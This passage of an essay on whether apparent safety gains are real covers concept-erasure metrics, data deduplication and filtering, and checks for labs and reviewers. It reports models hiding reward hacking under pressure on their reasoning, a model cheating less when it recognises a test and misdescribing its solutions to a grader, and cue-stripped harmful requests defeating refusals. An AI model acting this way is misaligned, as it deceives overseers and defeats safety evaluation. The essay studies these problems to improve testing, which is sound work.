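| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these rough numbers, disclosed shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while hidden ones quadrupled. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61%, so the model may also have written less about each shortcut it disclosed. The 26% refers to suspicious features, not a count of shortcuts, so the totals could be somewhat different.

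In a comparison run, the part of training that applied the pressure had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it fairly clear that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, but the experiment was small, and the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

An image model trained to lower NudeNet's score might similarly learn to draw nudity in a style that NudeNet doesn't detect, which is another reason to score the model with a tool that wasn't used in training.

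### Tests that fail to find failures

Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples had this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers test a defence by searching for such changes. If they find none, the defence looks robust, but the search may have missed changes that exist.

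Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine recently published defences. Seven relied on an effect that hindered the standard search for pictures that fool the classifier, although such pictures still existed. Tests that overcame this effect defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

They also published a list of symptoms that can reveal a faulty test:

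| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step search finds more failures than a search with many steps | The longer search should do at least as well |
| Testers who can't see inside the model find more failures than testers who can | Extra information shouldn't make a test weaker |
| A search with no limit on the changes still fails sometimes | Without a limit, it could replace the whole picture |
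| Random changes find failures that the search missed | The search should have found them |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't produce more failures | A larger limit still permits every smaller change |

All five follow from the idea that a stronger test shouldn't find fewer failures than a weaker one, which also applies to concept erasure. EBSG originally produced full nudity for two of the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. Kil and colleagues then generated 24 more pictures for each prompt, with noise added during sampling, and kept the one that NudeNet rated most unsafe. The judge found full nudity in only one of these 79 pictures.

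Choosing the worst of 24 pictures should usually reveal more failures than a single attempt. Here the difference is one picture, which could easily be chance, and the 24 didn't include the original attempt. Two other ways of choosing the picture also found one failure. But NudeNet may have missed a worse picture. Having the judge score all 24 would be more convincing.

A safety test can also be run too early. Alam and colleagues found that training a protected image model further on harmless pictures, for example to teach it a new style, often brought back the unsafe content unintentionally. The model's pictures remained coherent and high-quality, so a developer who checked only quality wouldn't notice. A near-perfect score measured right after an edit is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the versions people will actually use.

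Alam and colleagues combine scores for safety, prompt-following, quality and robustness to further training in a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. If a model scores 0.99 for safety, 0.9 for both prompt-following and quality, and 0.2 for robustness, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.49.

### Cues in safety datasets

Language models can get a high safety score by reacting to alarming words. *The AI safety illusion* (Golchin, 2026) summarises *Intent Laundering*, a paper by Golchin and Marc Wetter on AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. Many of the requests contain words like "steal" or phrases like "without getting caught" that make the harmful intent obvious. Someone with bad intentions would often avoid such language.

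Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests to remove these cues while keeping the harmful aim, and used another AI model to judge the answers. They counted an answer as a failure only if it was harmful and practically useful. The average failure rate across the models they tested rose from about 5% to 87% on AdvBench, and from about 14% to 80% on HarmBench.

Golchin concludes that the datasets mostly measure sensitivity to the cues. The change is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the rewriting altered more than individual words, so the cues may not account for all of it. The result also depends on the AI judge being right that the rewritten requests led to answers with the same practical use. Refusing blunt requests is still worthwhile because some people make them, but the original scores can't support a claim that a model refuses harmful requests in general.

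Reliance on cues would also help explain why models that refuse more of the harmful requests tend to refuse more of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. Both kinds of request use similar wording, so a model that reacts mainly to wording will treat them alike.

The datasets also contain many near-copies. In AdvBench, over 70% of the requests had a similarity score above 0.9, and more than 11% scored above 0.99. An equally large set of school maths problems was much more varied. Golchin and Wetter removed requests that scored above 0.9 before testing the models, but many published scores use the full sets.

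Near-duplicate test requests make a perfect score seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is. If a model fails none of n unrelated requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 500 requests, that limit is 0.6%. If the 500 are really 50 requests in ten versions each, and the model treats all ten alike, the limit is 6%. The 79 prompts in Ring-A-Bell give a limit of 3.8% even if they are all unrelated, so RECE may still sometimes produce full nudity despite its score of zero.

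### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a safety test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It affects tests of behaviour most directly, but it could also affect tests of dangerous abilities, where a model that deliberately did badly would look safer than it is. Google's assessment of chemical and biological risks covers both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

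One informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. It almost never cheated on most of them, and it cheated about 10% of the time overall. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time.

When the grading program reported cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug in the program because the score looked so good. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

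In a further test, peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with weak grading, which fits the idea that it behaves better mainly when a situation resembles a test of honesty.

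If those rates held more widely and a model recognised 80% of the tests in a safety evaluation, the measured cheating rate would be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%. In real use, where the model didn't think it was being tested, the rate would be 34%. The true gap could be larger, because the model may have suspected a test even without the added line.

### What the laboratories measured

Laboratories have taken evaluation awareness more seriously as models have improved. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) considered whether deception could have distorted its alignment audit, and listed the model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation as one factor. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

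Anthropic also began to report a measure that doesn't rely on the model saying that it has noticed a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to influence a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

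| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

(Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.)

These measurements seem to have had little effect on Anthropic's overall conclusions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The share of affected transcripts then rose by eight points with Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the rating stayed at "low", and tentatively agrees with it.

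The main objection from cheema is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 offers almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, the 43% is hard to use. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misbehaviour in 20 (2%), and awareness influenced 430 of the 1,000. If awareness made no difference to whether the model misbehaved, the true rate is 2%. If all 20 cases came from the other 570 transcripts, and the model would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in the 430, the true rate is 3.5%. In the worst case, all 20 came from the 570 and the model would have misbehaved in all 430 if it hadn't recognised the test, so the true rate is 45%.

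## When is the improvement real?

Some safety interventions could plausibly improve a model. Removing repeated text from training data makes a language model less likely to reproduce private text word for word, and leaves more of its training for text it hasn't seen. An intervention like this is more likely to produce a real gain than erasing nudity is. There is less reason to expect filtering out harmful material to improve quality, but several studies suggest it does little damage.

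### Removing duplicated text

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter language models, one on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without repeated passages of 50 or more tokens.

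Each model then generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9% of the original model's tokens were in long passages copied from that data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two models.

The researchers measured quality with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Removing repeated passages lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles by almost 3 points, while smaller models trained with different seeds varied by only about 1 point. Removing near-duplicate documents lowered perplexity on Wikipedia even more and gave the lowest perplexity on a set of news sentences.

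On C4's own test text, deduplication gave the smaller models no clear gain. Their perplexity stayed about the same on passages with no copies in the training data and got worse on passages with copies. The large models followed the same trend. We would expect worse perplexity on the copied passages if the original model had memorised them. Deduplication therefore seems to have produced a real gain on text from other sources, though the researchers trained each large model only once.

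In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on a deduplicated C4 did worse on a test, but the test text came from the regular C4, so it may have rewarded memorisation. The method of removing duplicates also matters. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), cutting out repeated passages worked better than hiding them from the training signal.

Developers still remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a first pass that removed 24% of the documents and a second that removed 43% of the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives memorisation as the reason, which would justify removing duplicates even if quality stayed the same.

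### Filtering harmful text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering documents about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. Their weak filter sent those documents to a classifier, which restored many of them.

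The table shows accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%, and on four general tests. The last column leaves out LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

| Filter (main stage, final stage) | Hazardous biology | General average | LAMBADA | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 39.66 | 56.05 | 47.08 | 59.04 |
| Strong, strong | 29.90 | 55.53 | 47.29 | 58.28 |
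| Strong, weak | 30.38 | 57.88 | 54.05 | 59.16 |
| Weak, weak | 30.50 | 57.37 | 51.81 | 59.22 |
| Weak, strong | 30.97 | 56.22 | 48.86 | 58.68 |

The best filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 1.83 points on the general average, but 1.74 of those points came from LAMBADA. It isn't obvious why removing biology would help a model finish a passage, and the model with the strongest filtering hardly gained on that test. The two largest LAMBADA gains came from models with the weak filter in the final stage, so the mix of documents at that stage may have caused them. The gains could also be due to chance, because the table gives one training run per filter.

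O'Brien and colleagues report that they saw no damage to general ability from filtering, and they don't claim an improvement. The results support "no detectable change" for most of the filters. With LAMBADA excluded, the strongest filtering lowered the score by 0.76 points, which could be a small loss or noise. The benefit was that the filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on it.

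In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. It showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests in other subjects.

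They also trained smaller models after removing 3% to 50% of tokens, and measured how well the models predicted biology text. For the same reduction in medical ability, removing tokens harmed biology prediction less than removing documents did. Filtering can therefore harm neighbouring subjects, and a multiple-choice test may be too coarse to detect the harm.

These filters may not work as well against every kind of harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn scientific facts, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere.

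### Filtering harmful images

The closest equivalent for image models comes from Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*. They collected about 8 million AI-generated images. An automatic classifier labelled 1.2% of them unsafe. They created different versions of the dataset by removing the unsafe images or adding extra copies of them, and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version. Each model generated images for 10,000 safety prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit harmful content, and for 30,000 COCO captions.

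| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output | FID | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |

Unsafe output rose with each increase in unsafe training images. The fully filtered model also had the lowest rate of unsafe output under three other safety classifiers. On the 1,000 harmless safety prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe.

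Quality showed no such trend. The four FID scores lie within 0.4 points, or about 1.4%, which is well within the range that training seeds alone can produce. The fully filtered model had the lowest (worst) ImageReward score, but the model with the most unsafe images had the second lowest. That pattern looks more like noise than harm from filtering, though Friedrich and colleagues measured quality for only one training seed per dataset.

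The safety result has stronger support. Retraining three of the models with a second seed changed their rates of unsafe output by no more than 0.4 points. An earlier check with five seeds is harder to trust. Friedrich and colleagues list 50 results for different combinations of training seed and image seed, and in eight cases swapping the two seeds gives exactly the same percentage. That many matches suggests a copying error.

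Even after the researchers filtered out every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, 13.6% of the new model's pictures were unsafe. The model can apparently combine harmless things it has learned into harmful pictures.

### Why "no detectable change" needs a margin

A small or noisy test will usually miss a difference even if one exists. "No detectable change" can therefore mean either that the difference was measured precisely as close to zero or that the test could not have detected one.

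An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models is small enough to ignore. Researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can call the models equivalent. When the true difference is outside the margin, the test has at most a 5% chance of leading them to that conclusion.

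Friedrich and colleagues gave no margin, but we can see what their FID scores would support. The fully filtered model scored 0.2 points worse than the model trained on the original data. If retraining changes FID by 1.3%, as in the seed experiments by Dufour and colleagues, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.36 and the difference has one of about 0.51. The interval is then

0.2 ± 1.645 × 0.51, or −0.6 to 1.0

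These numbers would establish equivalence within 1.5 points but not within 0.5. The model could still have lost almost one point, which is as large as most of the gains in the erasure papers. Ten training runs of each model would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.3 points either way, which is enough to test a margin of half a point if the true difference is close to zero.

The same problem affects O'Brien and colleagues' general average. LAMBADA scores differed by up to 7 points between their models, enough to move the average by 1.7 points. If that much variation comes from chance, one run of each model isn't enough to show that the models are equivalent to within one point.

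The margin should depend on what users would notice or care about, not on how noisy the test is. Otherwise, a noisier test would justify a wider margin and make equivalence easier to claim. Small losses can also add up. If a developer applies five interventions and each loses 0.8 points against a one-point margin, all five could pass while the final model loses 4 points.

An equivalence test can also be useful when a difference is statistically significant. For example, an FID change of 0.1 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 is almost certainly not due to chance, but it may be too small to matter.

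### What makes a gain credible

Deduplication lowered perplexity on Wikipedia, and DES lowered FID on COCO. Both changes look larger than seed noise, but the first is much easier to accept as an improvement. One reason is that the explanation for deduplication also correctly predicts worse scores on passages that the original model could memorise. Ahn and Jung designed DES to preserve quality, so their method gave no reason to expect a better FID.

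A mechanism stated beforehand can still support a false result. The flu vaccine had an obvious mechanism for reducing winter deaths, yet most of its apparent effect on them came from bias. Requiring a mechanism would also have ruled out some real gains, such as the one from Bing's ad titles. A prediction that could easily have failed, such as a loss on memorised text, is more convincing than a plausible mechanism.

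Researchers can also check whether a larger dose has a larger effect. The effect on unsafe output passed this test in the image study, but artifacts can pass it too. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that lowering the guidance scale steadily improved FID but worsened predicted human preference.

Real gains can fail the test because too much of a useful intervention may do harm. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports the best results from removing duplicates within each snapshot of the web. Four ways of removing more duplicates across snapshots discarded between 72% and 85% of the remaining tokens, and all four made the models worse. *DataComp-LM* (2024) suggests that aggressive deduplication may throw away too many good documents. Researchers should therefore say how they expect quality to change as the intervention increases, including where the trend might reverse.

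Agreement between metrics helps most when the metrics fail in different ways. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model on only 100,000 images, with the usual 1.2% unsafe. Its FID on COCO was better than that of the model trained on 7.9 million images (26.5 against 27.9), and so was its KID (10.6 against 14.0). Both scores were better for the model trained on almost 99% less data, so their agreement may reflect a shared error rather than better pictures.

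But FID and KID are computed from the same image features, and other measures gave the opposite result. CLIP score was slightly worse for the smaller dataset. On pictures from the safety prompts, a distance based on the DINO image network was also worse, at 71.1 for the smaller dataset and 36.4 for the larger one, probably because the pictures had become less varied.

Requiring every metric to improve would reject some real gains. If a model learns to draw hands with five fingers, people will notice, but FID and CLIP score may barely move. A contaminated test can also hide a gain. Suppose deduplication lowers perplexity from 20 to 19 on new text but raises it from 4 to 10 on memorised text. If memorised text makes up 4.6% of the test, overall perplexity falls only from 18.6 to 18.4. A fairer requirement is that no other metric gets worse in a way the proposed explanation doesn't predict.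 DES fails this requirement because it followed prompts less accurately.

The evidence for DES is better replicated, but the two groups that found a lower FID used the same kind of test, so an artifact of that test would appear in both results. A second group's replication is stronger evidence if the group trains its own models and measures quality differently.

Some replications of the finding that deduplication reduces memorisation are stronger tests than others. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the reduction in the same three models that Lee and colleagues had trained, which checks the measurement but not the training. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) examined a separately trained family of models and found only a slight reduction. Those models were trained on one and a half passes through the deduplicated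 data, so some of it was repeated, which may have weakened the effect.

A replication can fail even when the first result was right. *FineWeb2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of data from before and after deduplication, in several languages. Performance generally improved, but the gains varied widely between languages, and the amount of text available in each language didn't explain the differences. A group that tested only one of the languages with little or no gain could have concluded that deduplication doesn't improve language models.

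## Which checks should labs and reviewers run?

A lab that sees an unexpected improvement should start with the checks that need no new training, because these will expose many false gains. The table lists the main checks for an image model, roughly from least to most computation. A "set" is 10,000 pictures, the number that erasure papers often use to compute one FID score. Checks that need new edits come last because training time varies widely between methods.

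| Check | New work | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore both models with the same code | None if the lab saved the pictures, otherwise two sets | Copied baselines, mismatched files or settings |
| Bootstrap the difference and compute other metrics | None | Sampling noise, errors specific to Inception features |
| Inspect random pairs of pictures | About an hour | Common visible defects |
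| Ask people to compare pictures blind | 300 votes, about two hours in total | A large loss that the scores missed |
| Use new captions and other photographs | Two sets | Leakage, drift towards COCO |
| Sweep the guidance scale | Eight sets | Weaker prompt-following |
| Repeat the edit with new seeds | Four edits, eight sets | A lucky training run |
| Vary the strength of the edit | Four edits, four sets | A gain unrelated to the amount of safety training |
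| Run placebo fine-tuning | Five edits, five sets | Effects of the training procedure itself |

If a chip needs two seconds per picture, one set takes about five and a half hours.

### Checks on existing outputs

The lab should generate the base model's pictures itself instead of copying a published score. Both models need the same captions, starting noise, guidance scale, number of sampling steps, file format, scoring code and reference photographs.

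Labs and reviewers can use the same pictures to compute precision and recall, a bootstrap interval for the difference, and distances based on other networks' features. At least one of these networks should not have been used in the intervention.

For a language model, the lab can reread the saved answers. It can count refusals, answers the parser couldn't read and answers that hit the length limit, then list the questions on which the base model and the changed model differ. If the changed model gained 25 questions, but the base model had also answered 20 of them correctly in a form the parser couldn't read, most of the gain comes from formatting.

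### Alternatives to FID

FID combines a network that supplies features with a formula that compares them. An alternative can change either or both.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgement. They tested 41 image generators on four datasets and collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants. Participants judged one picture at a time as real or generated, and a higher error rate meant that a generator's pictures were more realistic.

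Diffusion models produced the most realistic pictures on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of faces, they roughly matched generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator. Yet GANs often had better FID scores. Stein and colleagues found that differences in variety didn't explain this, but that replacing Inception's features with those of DINOv2 resolved the disagreement. The choice of formula mattered much less, since the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance behind KID ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same features.

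This is good evidence for adding a DINOv2 distance, but it comes from comparing generators that differ much more than an edited model and its base model do, and none of them worked from text prompts. A DINOv2 distance still depends on the reference photographs, and Lee and Kim found that simple composition contributed heavily to it.

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes both the features and the formula. It uses CLIP features and a formula called maximum mean discrepancy:

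MMD = (average similarity among generated pictures) + (average similarity among real ones) − 2 × (average similarity between generated and real ones)

The similarity of two pictures with features x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If the two sets are alike, pictures are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. Unlike FID, the formula doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve.

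Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, point out two drawbacks. Someone has to choose σ, and the calculation compares every picture with every other, about 100 million comparisons within a set of 10,000. CLIP's features are another weakness, because training a network to match pictures with captions does little to make it keep details that captions leave out. Stein and colleagues considered DINOv2 a better replacement for Inception than CLIP.

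MIND, short for Monge Inception Distance, keeps Inception's features by default but compares them differently:

1. Pick a random direction in feature space and reduce each picture to its position along that direction.
2. Sort the positions of the generated pictures, and do the same for the real ones.
3. Pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and average the squared differences.
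4. Repeat for 100 to 1,000 directions, average the results and rescale them to resemble FID scores.

Suppose each picture has only one feature. Four real pictures have values of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and four generated ones have −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Both sets have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so FID is zero. MIND is about 0.59 before rescaling, because it compares the whole distribution.

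In tests on small ImageNet images, MIND reliably separated generated from real images with 5,000 of each, while FID needed more than 10,000. Berthet and colleagues also altered images, without visibly changing them, so that their features had nearly the right averages and covariances. This reduced FID to 11.2% of its original value and MMD to 12.2%, but MIND only to 31.1%, so MIND is harder to manipulate but still quite vulnerable. It also measures only the distance from a reference set, and Berthet and colleagues say they didn't design it to judge beauty or the legibility of text in images.

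*MSW* (2026) describes a metric that uses no trained network. It applies fixed filters to the pixels and compares the histograms of the results. It detects much fainter noise, blur and repeating patterns than FID or CMMD, with far fewer images, but it is poor at detecting changes in what an image shows. It could therefore be useful for finding a mismatch in resizing or compression.

No single replacement for FID solves the problem. For an edited model, using MIND with DINOv2 features and a second collection of photographs would avoid several of FID's weaknesses, but human judgments would still need to support the results.

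### Looking at the pictures

The lab should pick captions at random and inspect both models' pictures side by side. If 2% of the edited model's pictures have an obvious defect, 200 random pictures have a 98% chance of including at least one defective picture.

A blind comparison is more reliable because the people judging don't know which result the lab wants. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on image generation without guidance, describes a small one in which 20 people each saw 15 pairs of pictures and chose the better picture in each or declared a tie. The researchers hid which model had made each picture and randomised which appeared on the left.

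This produces 300 votes. If the models were equally good and nobody chose a tie, one model's share would fall between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time. A 60–40 result would be informative, but a 52–48 result would need about 2,400 votes to be statistically significant. The true range is wider because votes from the same person or on the same pair aren't independent.

In *SCALE*, participants weighed prompt-following, detail and realism in a single answer. Asking about these separately is better for a safety edit, since the edit may improve one and harm another. Leaving the caption out of the realism question would stop mistakes about the prompt from affecting the answer. Stein and colleagues also advise against asking people to judge whole sets of pictures, because one picture can determine their verdict on the whole set.

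Networks that predict human preference are a cheaper substitute for human raters, but they have their own bias. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports tests of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, at guidance scales from 5.5 to 20. Two of these networks, HPSv2 and ImageReward, generally gave higher scores as the scale rose, even when the colours became garish. A third, PickScore, was an exception.

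FID on COCO usually has the opposite bias to ImageReward. If an edit improves both scores, a change in effective guidance is a less likely explanation than if it improves only one.

### Sweeping the guidance scale

To check whether an edit has only weakened prompt-following, the lab should run both models at about five guidance scales and plot FID against CLIP score. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the result:

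| Model | Guidance scale | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.5 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| Base | 5 | 15.0 | 26.2 |
| Base | 3 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Edited | 7.5 | 15.4 | 25.5 |

The edit worsens the trade-off between FID and prompt-following, even though it appears to improve FID by 1.2 points at a guidance scale of 7.5. Turning down the base model's guidance until its CLIP score falls to the edited model's gives a better FID, 12.5.

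A lab can estimate which base scale to try before generating a full set. At one round of sampling, let d be the difference that the prompt makes to the base model's prediction. Let m be the difference between the edited model's final prediction and the base model's unprompted one. Then

effective guidance scale = ⟨m, d⟩ / ‖d‖²

If d is (2, 0) and m is (12, 3), the effective scale is 24/4 = 6. The remaining (0, 3) is a change that guidance alone couldn't produce. A fair comparison uses the base model at the effective scale averaged over the rounds.

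*Guidance Matters* introduced this calculation for eight new sampling methods. All eight beat ordinary guidance less often once the scales matched. One was a decoy that deletes random words from the prompt to create a weaker prediction for the sampler to move away from. The decoy raised predicted preference substantially without really improving the pictures. For edited models, the calculation is only a guide, because an edit can also change the unprompted prediction.

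Dufour and colleagues recommend finding each model's best scale with a golden-section search. The search tests two scales inside a range, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. Each search needs about 14 FID scores, which would take roughly 78 hours per model with sets of 10,000 pictures. Testing five fixed scales takes 28 hours and shows the whole trade-off. The scale with the lowest FID isn't necessarily the one people would choose.

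### Placebo fine-tuning

Repeating an edit with new seeds shows whether the gain is reliable, and varying the edit's strength shows whether quality changes along with safety. Neither check can separate the effect of the safety content from the effect of training itself. A placebo edit does this by keeping the number of examples, training steps, learning rate and loss the same, but replacing the unsafe concept with a harmless one.

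Suppose the real edit lowers FID by 1.1 points and the placebo lowers it by 0.9. Removing nudity can then account for only about 0.2 points of the improvement. The other 0.9 points could still be a real gain, since extra training might improve a model.

Leaving out the safety part of the training doesn't always make a good placebo. If a lab trained DES with only the loss term that keeps safe prompts in place, half of that term would have nothing to correct, because the edited encoder starts as an exact copy of the original. The other half uses the embedding of "nudity", so the placebo would still contain safety content.

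A better placebo for DES would erase a harmless concept, such as "volcano", using the same number of prompt pairs. The concept should be rare in the test captions so that removing it doesn't directly change the score. The lab should also check that the placebo changes the weights by about as much as DES does, and use several concepts in case one has an unusual effect. For a language model, the placebo examples should match the safety examples in length and format but contain ordinary requests and answers.

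### DES as a worked example

We can already answer several of these questions for DES from published data. Yousaf and colleagues scored DES and the base model under identical settings and still found an improvement, so a copied baseline doesn't explain the gain.

The appendix to Ahn and Jung's paper also contains what looks like an accidental test of training luck. They tried three ways of weighting the loss terms, and when the weight λ is 0.5, all three formulas are the same. If nothing else differed, these were three runs of one recipe:

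| Run with λ = 0.5 | FID | CLIP score | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weighting | 15.13 | 26.32 | 7.30% |
| Second weighting | 15.03 | 26.21 | 4.84% |
| Third weighting | 14.97 | 26.13 | 2.55% |

The three FID scores have a standard deviation of only 0.08, and each is about 1.5 points below the base model's 16.57. Three runs give a rough estimate of the noise, and the base model has just one score, but chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The attack success rate varied almost threefold, so the safety result may need repeated runs even more than FID does.

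Changing λ also changes the strength of the edit. A higher λ puts more weight on keeping safe prompts in place:

| λ | Attacks that succeeded | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.04% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| 0.6 | 9.70% | 15.23 | 26.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.55% | 14.97 | 26.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.98% | 14.96 | 26.11 |
| 0.3 (chosen) | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.18% | 18.77 | 24.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 58.53 | 17.41 |

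The mildest edit produced most of the FID gain, and stronger edits eventually reversed that gain, so FID and safety don't improve together across this range. Because even the mildest edit blocked most attacks, testing an edit too weak to have much effect on safety would help.

Ahn and Jung also scored the COCO captions closest to "nudity" separately from those furthest from it. FID fell by 1.73 points for the closest quarter and 1.21 for the furthest. If the gain came only from covering people up, the second group's FID should have changed very little. They suggest that visual quality improved, but CLIP score fell by almost a point in both groups.

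By contrast, predicted preference scores fell, with ImageReward dropping from 0.155 to −0.032 and PickScore from 21.43 to 21.02. Both drops are consistent with DES weakening the effect of prompts, but also with ordinary damage to the images.

The gain mostly disappeared on newer models:

| Model | FID before → after | CLIP score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19.51 → 19.54 | 26.46 → 26.26 |
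| Stable Diffusion 3 | 22.30 → 22.55 | 26.37 → 26.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 19.61 → 19.35 | 26.66 → 26.50 |
| FLUX.1 | 26.58 → 27.05 | 25.64 → 25.61 |

CLIP score also fell much less on these models than on Stable Diffusion v1.5, as we would expect if weaker prompts caused the original gain. The run with λ = 0.6 fits this explanation less well, because FID fell by 1.34 points while CLIP score hardly changed. CLIP score can miss a change in guidance, so only a guidance sweep would show whether the explanation is right.

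The version of DES that erases Van Gogh's style is the closest thing to a placebo, and it left FID almost unchanged. This suggests that the training procedure doesn't lower FID for every concept it erases. But that version used 1,600 prompts instead of 6,911 pairs, so it may have changed the model less.

The published results include no guidance sweep, matched placebo or blind human comparison. The sweep should come first, because it tests the leading explanation and needs no new training.

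### Questions for reviewers

Reviewers usually can't rerun a model, but they can spot several warning signs in a results table:

| Warning sign | Question for the authors |
|---|---|
| FID and CLIP score both fall | What does the base model score at lower guidance scales? |
| The base model's score differs from other papers' | Did you generate and score its pictures yourselves, with the same code and settings? |
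| The table gives no image count | How many generated and real pictures did you use for each model? |
| There are no error bars | How much does the difference vary across training and sampling seeds? |
| Test captions resemble the training or preservation data | What happens on captions written after you fixed the settings? |
| The paper reports one version of many | How many versions did you score, and which captions did you use to choose between them? |
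| The scoring model also guided the training | What does an unrelated model or a blind human comparison show? |

None of these proves that a gain is false. For example, a base score may differ from another paper's only because the two papers used different numbers of images. The question is whether both models in the comparison were treated the same way.

Choosing a favourable version may have slightly enlarged DES's FID gain, but it didn't create the gain. Ahn and Jung say they chose their setting for α, which controls how far DES pushes prompts away from nudity, partly because it gave the best FID. They also report the other settings, and 18 of the 29 runs that erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.5 had a better FID than the base model.

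Reviewers should also redo simple arithmetic. In another of Ahn and Jung's tables, a defence called negative prompting has attack success rates of 4.84%, 24.80%, 6.54% and 94.93%. These average 32.8%, but the table gives 78.04%, which is the base model's average. The FID and CLIP score in that row also match the base model's exactly, so someone probably copied all three figures by mistake. The error doesn't affect the result for DES, but it makes a rival defence look much weaker than it was.

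### What reporting checklists require

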